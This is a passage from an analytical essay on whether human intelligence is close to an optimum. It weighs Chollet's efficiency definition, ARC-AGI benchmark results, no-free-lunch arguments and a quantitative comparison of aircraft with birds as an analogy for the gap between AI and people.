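$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

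*Priors* are what the system knew at the start, and *experience* is what it encountered in training. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task goes beyond that training. A program that needed millions of practice games to become good at chess is highly skilled but, by this definition, has little intelligence.

Chollet also measures information by the length of programs, so his formula has the same problem with reference machines. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths. In Gurevich's example, the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, and the same task goes from almost the easiest to almost the hardest. Gurevich doubts that the mathematics is important to Chollet's approach, and the basic idea of efficient learning makes sense without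 it.

In a short 2026 post, Chollet used this idea to argue for the near-ceiling claim. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because a ball that is nearly round can only get marginally rounder. He believes human intelligence is already close to the optimum. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

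Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, and each example can at best rule out half of those left. No learner can be sure of finding the rule with fewer than ten examples. Someone who needs twelve is at 83% of the maximum efficiency, and a machine with unlimited computing power could save only two examples. A learner who already knew that the rule was one of 32 candidates would need only five, but Chollet would count that knowledge as a prior and wouldn't credit it to intelligence.

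Chollet treats speed, working memory and recall as separate from intelligence. He accepts that machines will be better at all three, but calls them "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", such as notebooks and databases. Towell objects that someone with 500 variables in a notebook still has to think about them a few at a time, so whether tools let people keep up with machines is a separate question.

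Even if Chollet is right that the ratio has a maximum, that maximum limits only how much skill a system gets from each unit of experience. A learner at 90% of the optimum can improve its ratio by only about 11%. It can still learn a million times as much from a million times the experience, just as an engineer can get more power by building a larger engine of the same efficiency.

### What would show that people are near the optimum

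For years, the main evidence for Chollet's view was that people learned from far fewer examples than machines did. This showed that machines were far from the optimum, but not that people were close to it. In 1980, the best chess players still beat every computer, yet much better play turned out to be possible.

Better evidence would come from tasks for which researchers can calculate the fewest examples or moves that any learner would need. If people needed only slightly more than that minimum on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, the near-ceiling claim would be well supported. A machine that learned the same tasks from much less experience than people, without more prior knowledge, would refute it.

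Chollet's own series of puzzles, ARC-AGI, comes closest to such a test. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People score about 85% on the original version, according to Towell. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The winning score in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entries had to run offline, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also mentions a model that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It was trained from scratch and has 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its low score may be more interesting by Chollet's definition, because the model probably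 started with much less knowledge than a large commercial one.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games that have no instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each game, ten people played for the first time, and the second-best of them set the human baseline. The organisers left out the best player to avoid building the baseline on an outlier. A system's score on each level is

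$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{baseline human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

so a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores just 1%. Only actions that change the state of the game count, and thinking is free. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

People solved every game, but a typical person wouldn't score 100%. Someone who takes 50% more actions than the baseline player scores only 44% on that level. Scores are capped at 100%, even for a machine that plays better than the baseline, so a perfect score means playing at least as well as a good beginner. That may be far from the best possible play.

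### How the machines did

In March, every leading model scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet as saying that any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The most recent scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around the model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A *provider adapter* also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

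| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores come from Faisal.

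The gap between the two columns is a problem for anyone who wants to separate memory from intelligence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, but not harnesses built specifically for the benchmark. That fits his view that tools can supply memory, but it also means that one model can get two very different scores on a test of intelligence, depending on how much it can remember.

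Because the score is capped, the number of actions tells us more about headroom. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It took 51.7% fewer on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, which would mean people needed about twice as many. These are launch figures, and ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Unless the revisions were very large, the median person is well short of the optimum on this measure.

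Chollet can reasonably reply that his definition divides skill by priors and experience, while the count of actions leaves out Astra's training, which involved far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games after ARC Prize published the format. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 contains a hint of this. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

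So the results neither refute nor support the claim that people learn about as much as possible from a given amount of experience. They do remove one argument for it, since machines no longer fail at the puzzles that people find easy. They also show that people facing a new game take many more actions than they need to, which matters if each action is an expensive experiment. ARC Prize says that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that AGI has arrived, and it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

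### Optimal for which problems?

"Close to the optimum" only makes sense relative to some set of problems. The best-known result here is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimisation. Under the theorem, all algorithms do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. A version for prediction is easy to check. If you have seen the first three digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s, exactly half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with a 0, so any method of guessing the next digit will be right half the time on average.

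Towell uses the theorem against Chollet, arguing that the human mind is round only in the dimensions that evolution tested and that the theorem "guarantees" it is flat elsewhere. The Intrinsic Perspective essay uses a looser version against superintelligence, arguing that any change that makes a mind better at some problems makes it worse at others. It compares a superintelligence to an organism that outcompetes every species in every habitat, something one can define but never build.

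The theorem can't support either conclusion by itself. It gives every possible problem equal weight, and almost all of those problems are patternless noise that nobody could learn anything from. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* made this point and added that our universe doesn't seem to be like that. If some problems are more likely than others, one learner can be better than another overall. AIXI can have the highest average score because the Legg–Hutter formula gives more weight to simple environments. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be far from that limit.

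Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make a better argument against Chollet in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans only seem general because we don't notice what we can't do. They point out that evolution made people good at the problems it gave them, such as moving around and handling objects. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer, and we call him good because we compare him with other people.

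Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their answer is more relevant here because headroom depends on what people can actually do.

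Chess programs that beat people don't refute Chollet, because he measures intelligence by how efficiently a skill is learned, and Carlsen needed far fewer games to acquire his skill than a self-taught program does. Goldfeder and colleagues use a similar measure, how quickly machines learn new tasks, but they would include important tasks that people can't do at all. The claim that people are near the ceiling is most plausible for problems like those our ancestors faced, and much less plausible for protein folding. The claim that there is a large gap above people covers most intellectual work, much of which is only a few centuries old.

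### Zenil's flawless predictor

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his team have built an intelligence test that doesn't rely on human standards. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil described superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction. A superintelligent system would find every pattern in its data and predict everything that isn't random. The test draws on the same theory of program length as the Legg–Hutter score. Language models have to predict and generate short sequences, and work backwards from data to the process that produced it. Zenil treats this as compression, just as a theory of planetary motion compresses centuries of observations into a few equations.

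Zenil criticizes ARC for rewarding machines that behave like people, which isn't necessarily the same as being intelligent. On his team's test, newer versions of language models did worse than older ones, and he suspects that developers are tuning them for human-centred tests. This result is hard to reconcile with newer models' success in solving old mathematical problems. Zenil credits that success to systems that combine a language model with symbolic tools, so his results may apply more to language models on their own than to the products people use.

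Zenil's standard has a clear maximum, but perfect compression is uncomputable, as AIXI is, so no general procedure could confirm that a system had reached it. Zenil also says humans can't be superintelligent, because a superintelligence "would have to be superhuman and flawless". This places people below the maximum by definition, but doesn't measure how far below it they are.

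## How aircraft compare with birds, measured

Speed, range and weight all have an agreed unit and a true zero, so flight can be measured in the way people would like to measure intelligence. Dividing the best aircraft's figure by the best bird's gives a ratio of over two million on one measure and below one on several others.

### Getting off the ground

Four forces act on anything that flies. Weight pulls it down, and lift, which wings produce by pushing air downwards, holds it up. Drag is the resistance of the air, and thrust from an engine or from flapping overcomes it. In steady level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the power needed is

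$$P = \frac{WV}{L/D}$$

where $W$ is the weight, $V$ the speed and $L/D$ the *lift-drag ratio*, the amount of lift a flier gets for each unit of drag.

The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 weighed about 340 kg with its pilot and flew at about 13 metres per second. With a lift-drag ratio of around 6, it needed about 7 kilowatts. Its engine produced about 9 kilowatts, which left almost nothing to spare after propeller losses. A fit cyclist can sustain about a third of a kilowatt. That is far too little for a machine like the Flyer, and it helps explain why medieval inventors failed when they jumped from towers wearing home-made wings. Greydanus (2020) notes in *The Story of Airplane Wings* that most of these jumps ended in death or serious injury.

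Flight has a clear threshold, because a machine with slightly too little power for its weight stays on the ground. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo's essay on forecasting AI, plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and finds that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight determined who invented it. Insight still mattered a good deal. By 1900, inventors had patented dozens of aircraft that could never have flown. Greydanus recounts that the Wrights discovered that a number everyone used to calculate lift was about 60% too high, and that they tested hundreds of wing shapes in a small wind tunnel.

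### The best bird and the best aircraft

The Flyer's first flight covered 37 metres, so at that point birds were ahead on almost everything. The records now look like this:

| Measure | Best bird | Best aircraft | Aircraft ÷ bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight held up in a sustained hover | Giant hummingbird, 0.02 kg | Mi-26 helicopter, about 50,000 kg | 2,500,000 |
| Payload | Bald eagle, 6.8 kg (reported) | Antonov An-225, 253,800 kg | 37,000 |
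| Speed in level flight | Common swift, 112 km/h | SR-71 jet, 3,530 km/h | 32 |
| Range without feeding or refuelling | Bar-tailed godwit, 13,560 km | GlobalFlyer, 41,467 km | 3.1 |
| Altitude | Rüppell's vulture, 11,300 m | Helios, 29,500 m | 2.6 |
| Weight × distance per unit of energy | Wandering albatross, 1.4–3.0 kg·m/J | Boeing 747-400, 0.39–0.83 kg·m/J | about 0.3 |
| Time in the air | Common swift, 10 months | Zephyr, 67 days | 0.2 |
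| Landing on a branch | Most songbirds, many times a day | A few research drones | below 1, but no agreed unit |
| Self-repair in flight | Swifts regrow wing feathers | None | 0 |

The largest ratios mostly reflect size. The An-225 carried about 0.9 times its own empty weight. A bald eagle weighs perhaps 5 or 6 kg, so if one really did lift a 6.8 kg fawn, it carried more than its own weight. Relative to body weight, the aircraft-to-bird payload ratio falls from 37,000 to below one. Nuber and Stein (2025), in *Biological Engineering*, describe fixed-wing aircraft as far beyond anything in nature in speed and size, but still limited in hovering and manoeuvring.

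The ratio of the SR-71's speed to a bird's depends on which bird record is used and whether dives count. Henningsson, Johansson and Hedenström recorded the swift at 31.1 metres per second during a "screaming party", a social display in which swifts fly about twice as fast as they do on migration. Scientific American's *This Super Speedy Bird Barely Stops to Sleep* lists this as the fastest level flight recorded for any bird. An older, doubtful figure of 47 metres per second for the white-throated needletail would cut the ratio from 32 to 21. Guinness World Records' *Fastest bird (diving)* puts diving peregrine falcons at about 320 km/h, and possibly up to 389, which would make the SR-71 only 9 to 11 times as fast.

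How far and how long something can fly depends on whether it can collect energy on the way. The godwit can't, so it lives on its own fat. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record* describes a four-month-old bird that flew from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days in 2022. The aeroplane Voyager flew three times as far in nine days when it circled the world without refuelling in 1986.

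Hedenström, Norevik and colleagues fitted common swifts, which eat insects in flight, with small motion loggers and found them airborne for more than 99% of the ten months between breeding seasons (*Annual 10-Month Aerial Life Phase in the Common Swift Apus apus*, 2016). Most landed occasionally, but some never did during that time. The machine that comes closest to this endurance is Zephyr, an uncrewed solar aircraft that flew for 67 days in 2025 (AALTO, *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight*, 2025). It ended up in the Indian Ocean, and Aerospace America reports that it was the second prototype the company had lost within three years and that the target is a 200-day flight.

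A record can also be far ahead of the ordinary machines of its kind. ApusNeo, a newer solar aircraft, has reached 14,500 metres, about 1.3 times as high as the vulture. *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that it had been flying for 80 hours, with a target of 100. The godwit flew for about 265 hours.

Experts have misjudged the limit of birds' endurance. The first godwits that researchers tracked across the Pacific flew for eight or nine days, and *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean* notes that such flights far exceeded earlier estimates of the maximum for flapping birds. *Actogram analysis of free-flying migratory birds* (2017) judged that these flights were probably very close to the true maximum, five years before the 11-day flight.

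Machines have made the least progress in self-repair, and no aircraft can regrow its wings. *Migration Routes and Strategies in a Highly Aerial Migrant, the Common Swift* reports that a swift takes about six months to replace its wing feathers, roughly the length of the winter it spends in the air.

### Energy per kilogram and kilometre

The research group AI Impacts, in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), compared two animals with nine machines. Its main measure is the weight moved, including the flier itself, times the distance covered, divided by the energy used. These are some of its middle estimates:

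| Flier | kg·m/J |
|---|---|
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.042 |
| Vickers Vimy, a bomber of the First World War | 0.17 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 |
| P-51 Mustang, a fighter of the Second World War | 0.38 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 |

Engineers have improved on the Wright Flyer's energy efficiency, adjusted for weight, about fifteenfold, which makes aircraft more efficient than the butterfly but less efficient than the albatross. Without the adjustment for weight, the butterfly flies more than a hundred million times as far per kilojoule as a 747, mostly because it weighs about half a gram.

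In 2022, AI Impacts added Zephyr to the comparison at 111.7 kg·m/J, about fifty times the albatross's figure, and changed its conclusion to say that engineers beat evolution. But AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculates this figure by dividing the length of an entire solar flight, 56,000 km, by the energy in one battery charge. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* reports that the flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, and the sun recharged the batteries throughout. If Zephyr used one full charge a night, the figure would fall to 1.8, and it would be lower still if we counted the solar power that drove the propellers by day.

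The power formula gives another way to check such figures. Without help from wind or sun, a flier's score on this measure is

$$\frac{\text{weight} \times \text{distance}}{\text{energy}} = \frac{\eta\,(L/D)}{g}$$

where the weight is in kilograms, $\eta$ is the share of the fuel's energy that ends up pushing the flier forward, and $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. A score of 111.7 would need a lift-drag ratio of at least 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70.

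The albatross's score has a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves out the energy the bird gets from the wind. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divides the bird's average speed by the energy its body burns. Muscle turns only about a quarter of its fuel into work, so without wind energy, even the lower score of 1.4 would need a lift-drag ratio of about 55. Henningsson, Spedding and Hedenström, in *Vortex wake and flight kinematics of a swift in cruising flight*, estimated a ratio of about 13 for a flapping swift, the highest figure for any bird at the time. The albatross is very good at extracting energy from wind, but its score doesn't show that its body is three or four times as efficient as a jet. A bird that flaps the whole way would make a fairer comparison.

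### How far a full tank goes

The Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet, gives the distance a flier can cover on the fuel it carries. A heavier flier needs more lift, which brings more drag, so it burns fuel faster. Suppose it burns a fixed fraction $x$ of its current weight every hour. Adding up the hours until the fuel runs out gives

$$R = \frac{V}{x}\,\ln(1+f)$$

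where $R$ is the range, $V$ the speed and $f$ the weight of the fuel divided by the weight of everything else. For a jet, $x$ is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, divided by the lift-drag ratio.

Hedenström (2010), in *Extreme Endurance Migration*, applied the same equation to godwits. A godwit sets off with 1.21 times its lean weight in fuel, flies at about 58 km/h and burns 0.42% of its weight an hour:

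$$R = \frac{58}{0.0042} \times \ln(2.21) \approx 11{,}000 \text{ km}$$

A long-haul airliner might fly at 900 km/h with a lift-drag ratio of 17, burning 0.6 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust. It then burns about 3.5% of its weight an hour. If its fuel weighs 0.65 times as much as everything else,

$$R = \frac{900}{0.035} \times \ln(1.65) \approx 13{,}000 \text{ km}$$

The airliner burns fuel, as a share of its weight, eight times as fast as the godwit burns fat, but it flies more than fifteen times as fast. Body fat holds about 39 megajoules per kilogram and jet fuel about 43, so the godwit's efficiency is about 0.35 kg·m/J and the airliner's about 0.6. The airliner is therefore 1.7 times as efficient as the godwit, but it was 0.3 times as efficient as the albatross. Whether the aircraft or the bird is more efficient depends on which bird we choose and whether we count the wind.

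The logarithm in the equation means that each extra tonne of fuel adds less range than the last. To double its range, the airliner would need fuel weighing 1.7 times as much as everything else, up from 0.65 times. GlobalFlyer, the record holder, was more than four-fifths fuel by weight at take-off. No aircraft can be all fuel, so range on carried fuel has a practical limit, although better engines and wings can raise it. Solar aircraft and swifts avoid this limit by collecting energy as they fly, so their range depends on how long they can last before something breaks.

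### Drag near the speed of sound

Flying faster becomes harder near the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Greydanus explains that a shock wave then forms and drag rises sharply. Engineers can delay this by sweeping the wings back or changing their shape. In 1965, Richard Whitcomb used putty in a wind tunnel to make a wing with a flatter top, and airliners now use wings of this kind to cruise at around 85% of the speed of sound.

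The rise in drag means that flying faster takes more power, but it doesn't prevent it. The Bell X-1 rocket plane flew faster than sound in 1947. A more natural end point for level flight is about 28,000 km/h, the speed at which a craft just above the atmosphere is in orbit and needs no lift. That is 250 times the swift's speed and eight times the SR-71's.

Gabrielli and von Karman (1950), in *What Price Speed?*, looked for a general rule about the cost of speed. They collected figures for ships, cars, trains, airships and aeroplanes, and calculated for each

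$$\varepsilon = \frac{P}{WV}$$

which is the installed power divided by weight times top speed. It measures the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance. When they plotted the best vehicles of each type, none fell below a line at about

$$\varepsilon = 0.000175\,V$$

with $V$ in miles per hour. (Copies of the paper that give 0.00175 can't be right, because its own airliners would then be far below the minimum.) At 320 mph the line gives 0.056, and the best airliners of 1950 managed about 0.08. Along the line, doubling the speed doubles the energy for each mile and quadruples the power for each tonne.

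Each type of vehicle touches the line only over a narrow range of speeds, and going faster than that takes much more power. Large ships touch it at 30 to 40 mph, when they start to make big waves, and aeroplanes at 500 to 600 mph, as they approach the speed of sound.

The line describes the best vehicles built by 1950. Gabrielli and von Karman called their conclusions tentative and asked manufacturers to send in counterexamples. They suspected that the line's position depended on the strength of materials, in which case stronger alloys would shift it. They left out vehicles coupled together, such as American freight trains, which at 60 mph needed only about a quarter of the line's minimum. A proposed rocket that would glide back from the upper atmosphere at an average of 4,500 mph came out at about 0.2, compared with the line's minimum of almost 0.8 at that speed, but it could have carried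 very little.

Later versions of the diagram replace total weight with payload, as Gabrielli and von Kármán had hoped someone would, or replace power with the energy a vehicle actually uses. In *Karman & Gabrielli asked 1950*, Putri, Frank and colleagues (2023) ask how much climate damage a gain in speed is worth. They suggest that people might accept twice the energy for twice the speed, which is the same trade-off as along the 1950 line.

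### Why airliners stopped getting faster

For decades, airliners became faster and more economical at the same time. Gabrielli and von Karman observed that top speeds had risen from about 200 mph for the DC-3 to 360 mph for the DC-6, while the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance had fallen. Jets then raised cruising speeds to about 560 mph (900 km/h) by around 1960, and those speeds have barely changed since.

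Airliners can fly much faster than this, even though a graph of their speeds would seem to show a ceiling. Airlines flew Concorde at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, and the SR-71 flew faster still. But Concorde's lift-drag ratio at cruising speed was only about 7, and it burned about 17% of its weight an hour. Dividing its speed of about 2,150 km/h by that rate, as in the Breguet equation, gives about 12,600 km, about half the figure for an ordinary airliner. Concorde could cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific. It carried about 100 passengers and used several times as much fuel per person as a 747.

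Supersonic aircraft also make a loud boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many of the most profitable routes. Smaller increases in speed had little appeal either. Flying 10% faster would save about 35 minutes on a seven-hour flight, when passengers might already spend three hours getting to and through the airport, and drag rises most steeply at those speeds.

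Flying faster is expensive because of physics, but airliner speeds levelled off where they did because of what passengers will pay. If fuel were almost free and nobody minded the noise, airliners would probably be much faster. Engineers kept improving what airlines did want, such as fuel economy, and a new airliner burns roughly half as much fuel per passenger as the early jets did.

### A gap for each measure

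The gap between aircraft and birds is well defined once we say what we are measuring and under what conditions. For speed, we need to say whether diving counts, and for range, whether the flier may feed, refuel or use sunlight on the way. Anyone can then check the ratio and recalculate it when a record is broken.

There is no single figure for flight in general. The geometric mean, a natural way to average ratios, is about 55 for the seven rows of the table with positive ratios. Without the two rows about lifting weight, it is about 1.7. Including self-repair, where the ratio is zero, makes the mean zero. Adding more rows about size or landing in trees could also change the result.

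People choose the measure based on what they need flight for. An airline that has to move 400 passengers across an ocean would compare payload, not the ability to perch on a branch.

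## What can and cannot be inferred from flight

An SR-71 flies about 32 times as fast as a swift, but drawing conclusions about AI from that ratio requires an argument from analogy. People have used flight to argue that a machine needn't copy nature, that the brain's complexity doesn't show that AI is hard to build, that machines can far outdo nature, and that machines still lack many natural abilities. Flight supports some of these arguments much better than others, so each needs its own test.

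### How to test an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of arguments by analogy. Two things are alike in some known ways, and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this form to argue that other planets might be inhabited, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the earth does.

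You can't tell good analogies from bad ones by counting similarities. For example, "the same colour as" for swans and "the same length as" for lines follow the same logical rules. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But the fact that white swans gather in groups is no reason to think that lines of equal length do.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing the two cases in an analogy side by side in a table. The rows show what the cases share and where they differ, and the columns show how the features of each case are connected. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features were causally connected to the feature being inferred, and if no known difference removed an essential part of that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. By Hesse's standard, the comparison failed once they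 found that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

Her causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but it was a good guess. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore allows other kinds of connection, such as a statistical or mathematical one. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) argues that the connection must be clear in the familiar case and that there must be no known obstacle to the same connection in the new one. John Norton, the philosopher named in the title, replies that only facts about the particular cases, and no general scheme, can justify an analogy. On either view, we have to find out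 why aircraft turned out as they did and whether the same reason applies to thinking.

Here is how the table might look for flight:

| | Flight | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Birds evolved on a tight budget of energy and weight | So did brains |
| Alike | Engineers can use materials and power sources that no animal has | The same |
| Different | Agreed units and a tested theory | Disputed measures and no theory that predicts performance |
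| Different | Aircraft don't design aircraft | AI can help design AI |
| Different | Engineers wanted a few of the things birds do | AI companies want most of what people do |
| Inferred | Aircraft far exceed birds on some measures | AI can far exceed people across most intellectual work |

In the last row, "some measures" on the left becomes "most intellectual work" on the right, which is a broader claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the common rule that a weaker conclusion is easier to support. Flight could much more easily support the weaker claim that "AI can far exceed people at some intellectual work."

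### A machine needn't copy nature

Paul Armer used flight to make this point in 1960, and many others have since. In *Time Is*, a 1964 conference talk, Campaigne observed that the solution to flight came from the propeller and the internal combustion engine, neither of which exists in nature. Their developers cared more about engines than about imitating birds.

Hayes and Ford develop the comparison in the most detail in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They criticize Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Early inventors put beaks on their flying machines, and a textbook on aircraft design still included flapping wings in 1911. Hayes and Ford think copying birds was sensible at first, because when nobody knew how birds fly, copying everything was one way to discover which parts mattered. But progress came when the Wright brothers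 separated the problem into power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and control, and solved each part by any means available. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig add in their AI textbook that no aeronautics text defines the field's goal as building machines that can fool pigeons. In a 2019 talk, Ford again noted that the Wrights asked about lift and stability, not about flapping or feathers.

This argument passes the test easily. Lift depends on how air moves around a wing, so a metal wing can produce it as well as a feathered one. Similarly, whether a proof is valid or a chess move is good doesn't depend on what produced it. There is also direct evidence from AI, as *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) cites the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold as systems that outperform people without reasoning as they do.

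Flight supports the view that AI doesn't have to copy the brain, but its history counts against the stronger claim, which some people make, that AI researchers can ignore the brain. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Building Artificial Intelligence?* (George, 2017) points out that people got the idea of flying without flapping from watching eagles soar. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola et al., 2022) adds that the pioneers of aviation studied birds and that some engineers still do. Similarly, studies of the cat's visual system inspired the convolutional networks that made computers good at recognising images.

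Banerjee has a different reservation, which is about which machines people should want rather than how intelligent machines can become. Passengers don't care whether an aeroplane flies the way a bird does, but people may want an AI to reason in ways they can follow, because that makes it easier to check and to trust. An AI whose reasoning people can't follow could be more capable and still be a worse choice for a hospital.

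### What the brain's complexity shows

Kokotajlo disputes the common argument that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so intricate, efficient and poorly understood. He imagines a debate between two forecasters, Shorty and Longs, set both in the late 1800s and in the present. In the 1800s version, Shorty says that a flying machine should follow within a few years once engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to get there. Longs was right that bird flight was poorly understood, but wrong about when a flying machine would arrive.

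The present-day Shorty says the same about *neural networks*, the programs behind modern AI, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. In Shorty's view, once engineers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AI should be possible in principle, and working out the details should take at most a few years.

Kokotajlo's reply to the argument from complexity goes like this:

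1. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for human-level AI.
2. Evolution still wouldn't have built one. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and would make birth and movement harder, so clever shortcuts in a small brain were a better option.
3. Nor could evolution simply allow ten times as much learning, because a longer childhood gives an animal more time to be eaten. Built-in instincts were safer.
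4. Evolution was testing millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so intricate improvements cost it almost nothing extra.
5. Much of the brain's structure may exist to make people want food, safety and children, not to make them clever.
6. The brain would therefore look just as intricate whether human-level AI was easy or hard to build.

Bayes' rule shows why the last step matters:

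$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{intricate})}{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{intricate})} = \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})} \times \frac{P(\text{intricate}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{intricate}\mid\text{hard})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to build, and that the brain is 95% likely to be intricate if AI is easy to build and 99% likely if it is hard. Learning that the brain is intricate then lowers the probability that AI is easy to build only to 49%.

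One strength of this reasoning is that it doesn't depend much on flight. Birds mainly provide an example in which it worked. Nobody understood soaring before the Wrights, and aeroplanes succeeded without it. Kokotajlo accepts that a better opposing argument is possible, but it would have to show that human-level AI needs some particular property of the brain, such as learning from little data, and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after the networks are large enough. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or control in the air, and been wrong.

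Shorty's positive forecast has weaker support. Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he saw any data, and his graph of engines over time supported the guess. The data are incomplete, and many of the points for steam engines are too low because they include the weight of the whole locomotive. But flight has a clear threshold in power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo gives no reason to expect a similar threshold in size and training time, an omission he acknowledges. He calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a study of other technologies with a counterpart in nature.

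Nuclear fusion would count against Shorty's argument. The sun shows that fusion can release energy, and physicists have long known the temperatures and pressures it requires, but fusion power has taken far longer than its early supporters expected. Longs could also point out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. That might mean human-level intelligence is harder to produce, or only that large brains rarely help animals enough to make up for the extra food they require.

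Kokotajlo is writing about how soon human-level AI will arrive, but people also use the argument from complexity to support the near-ceiling claim. They argue that such a finely tuned brain must be close to the best possible. Tuning shows only that a design is good within its constraints. An albatross is superbly tuned for crossing oceans on very little food, but studying one could not have shown how fast a jet can fly.

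### Exceeding nature by a wide margin

Aircraft became much faster than birds because engineers weren't bound by the limits of a bird's body. A bird has to grow from an egg, find food and power itself with muscle, while a jet engine burns fuel at temperatures no animal could survive. The brain has similar limits, and Banerjee lists slow neurons, a restricted energy supply and a small memory. Computers don't share these limits, so this part of the analogy holds and gives a reason to expect machines to surpass people on some measures.

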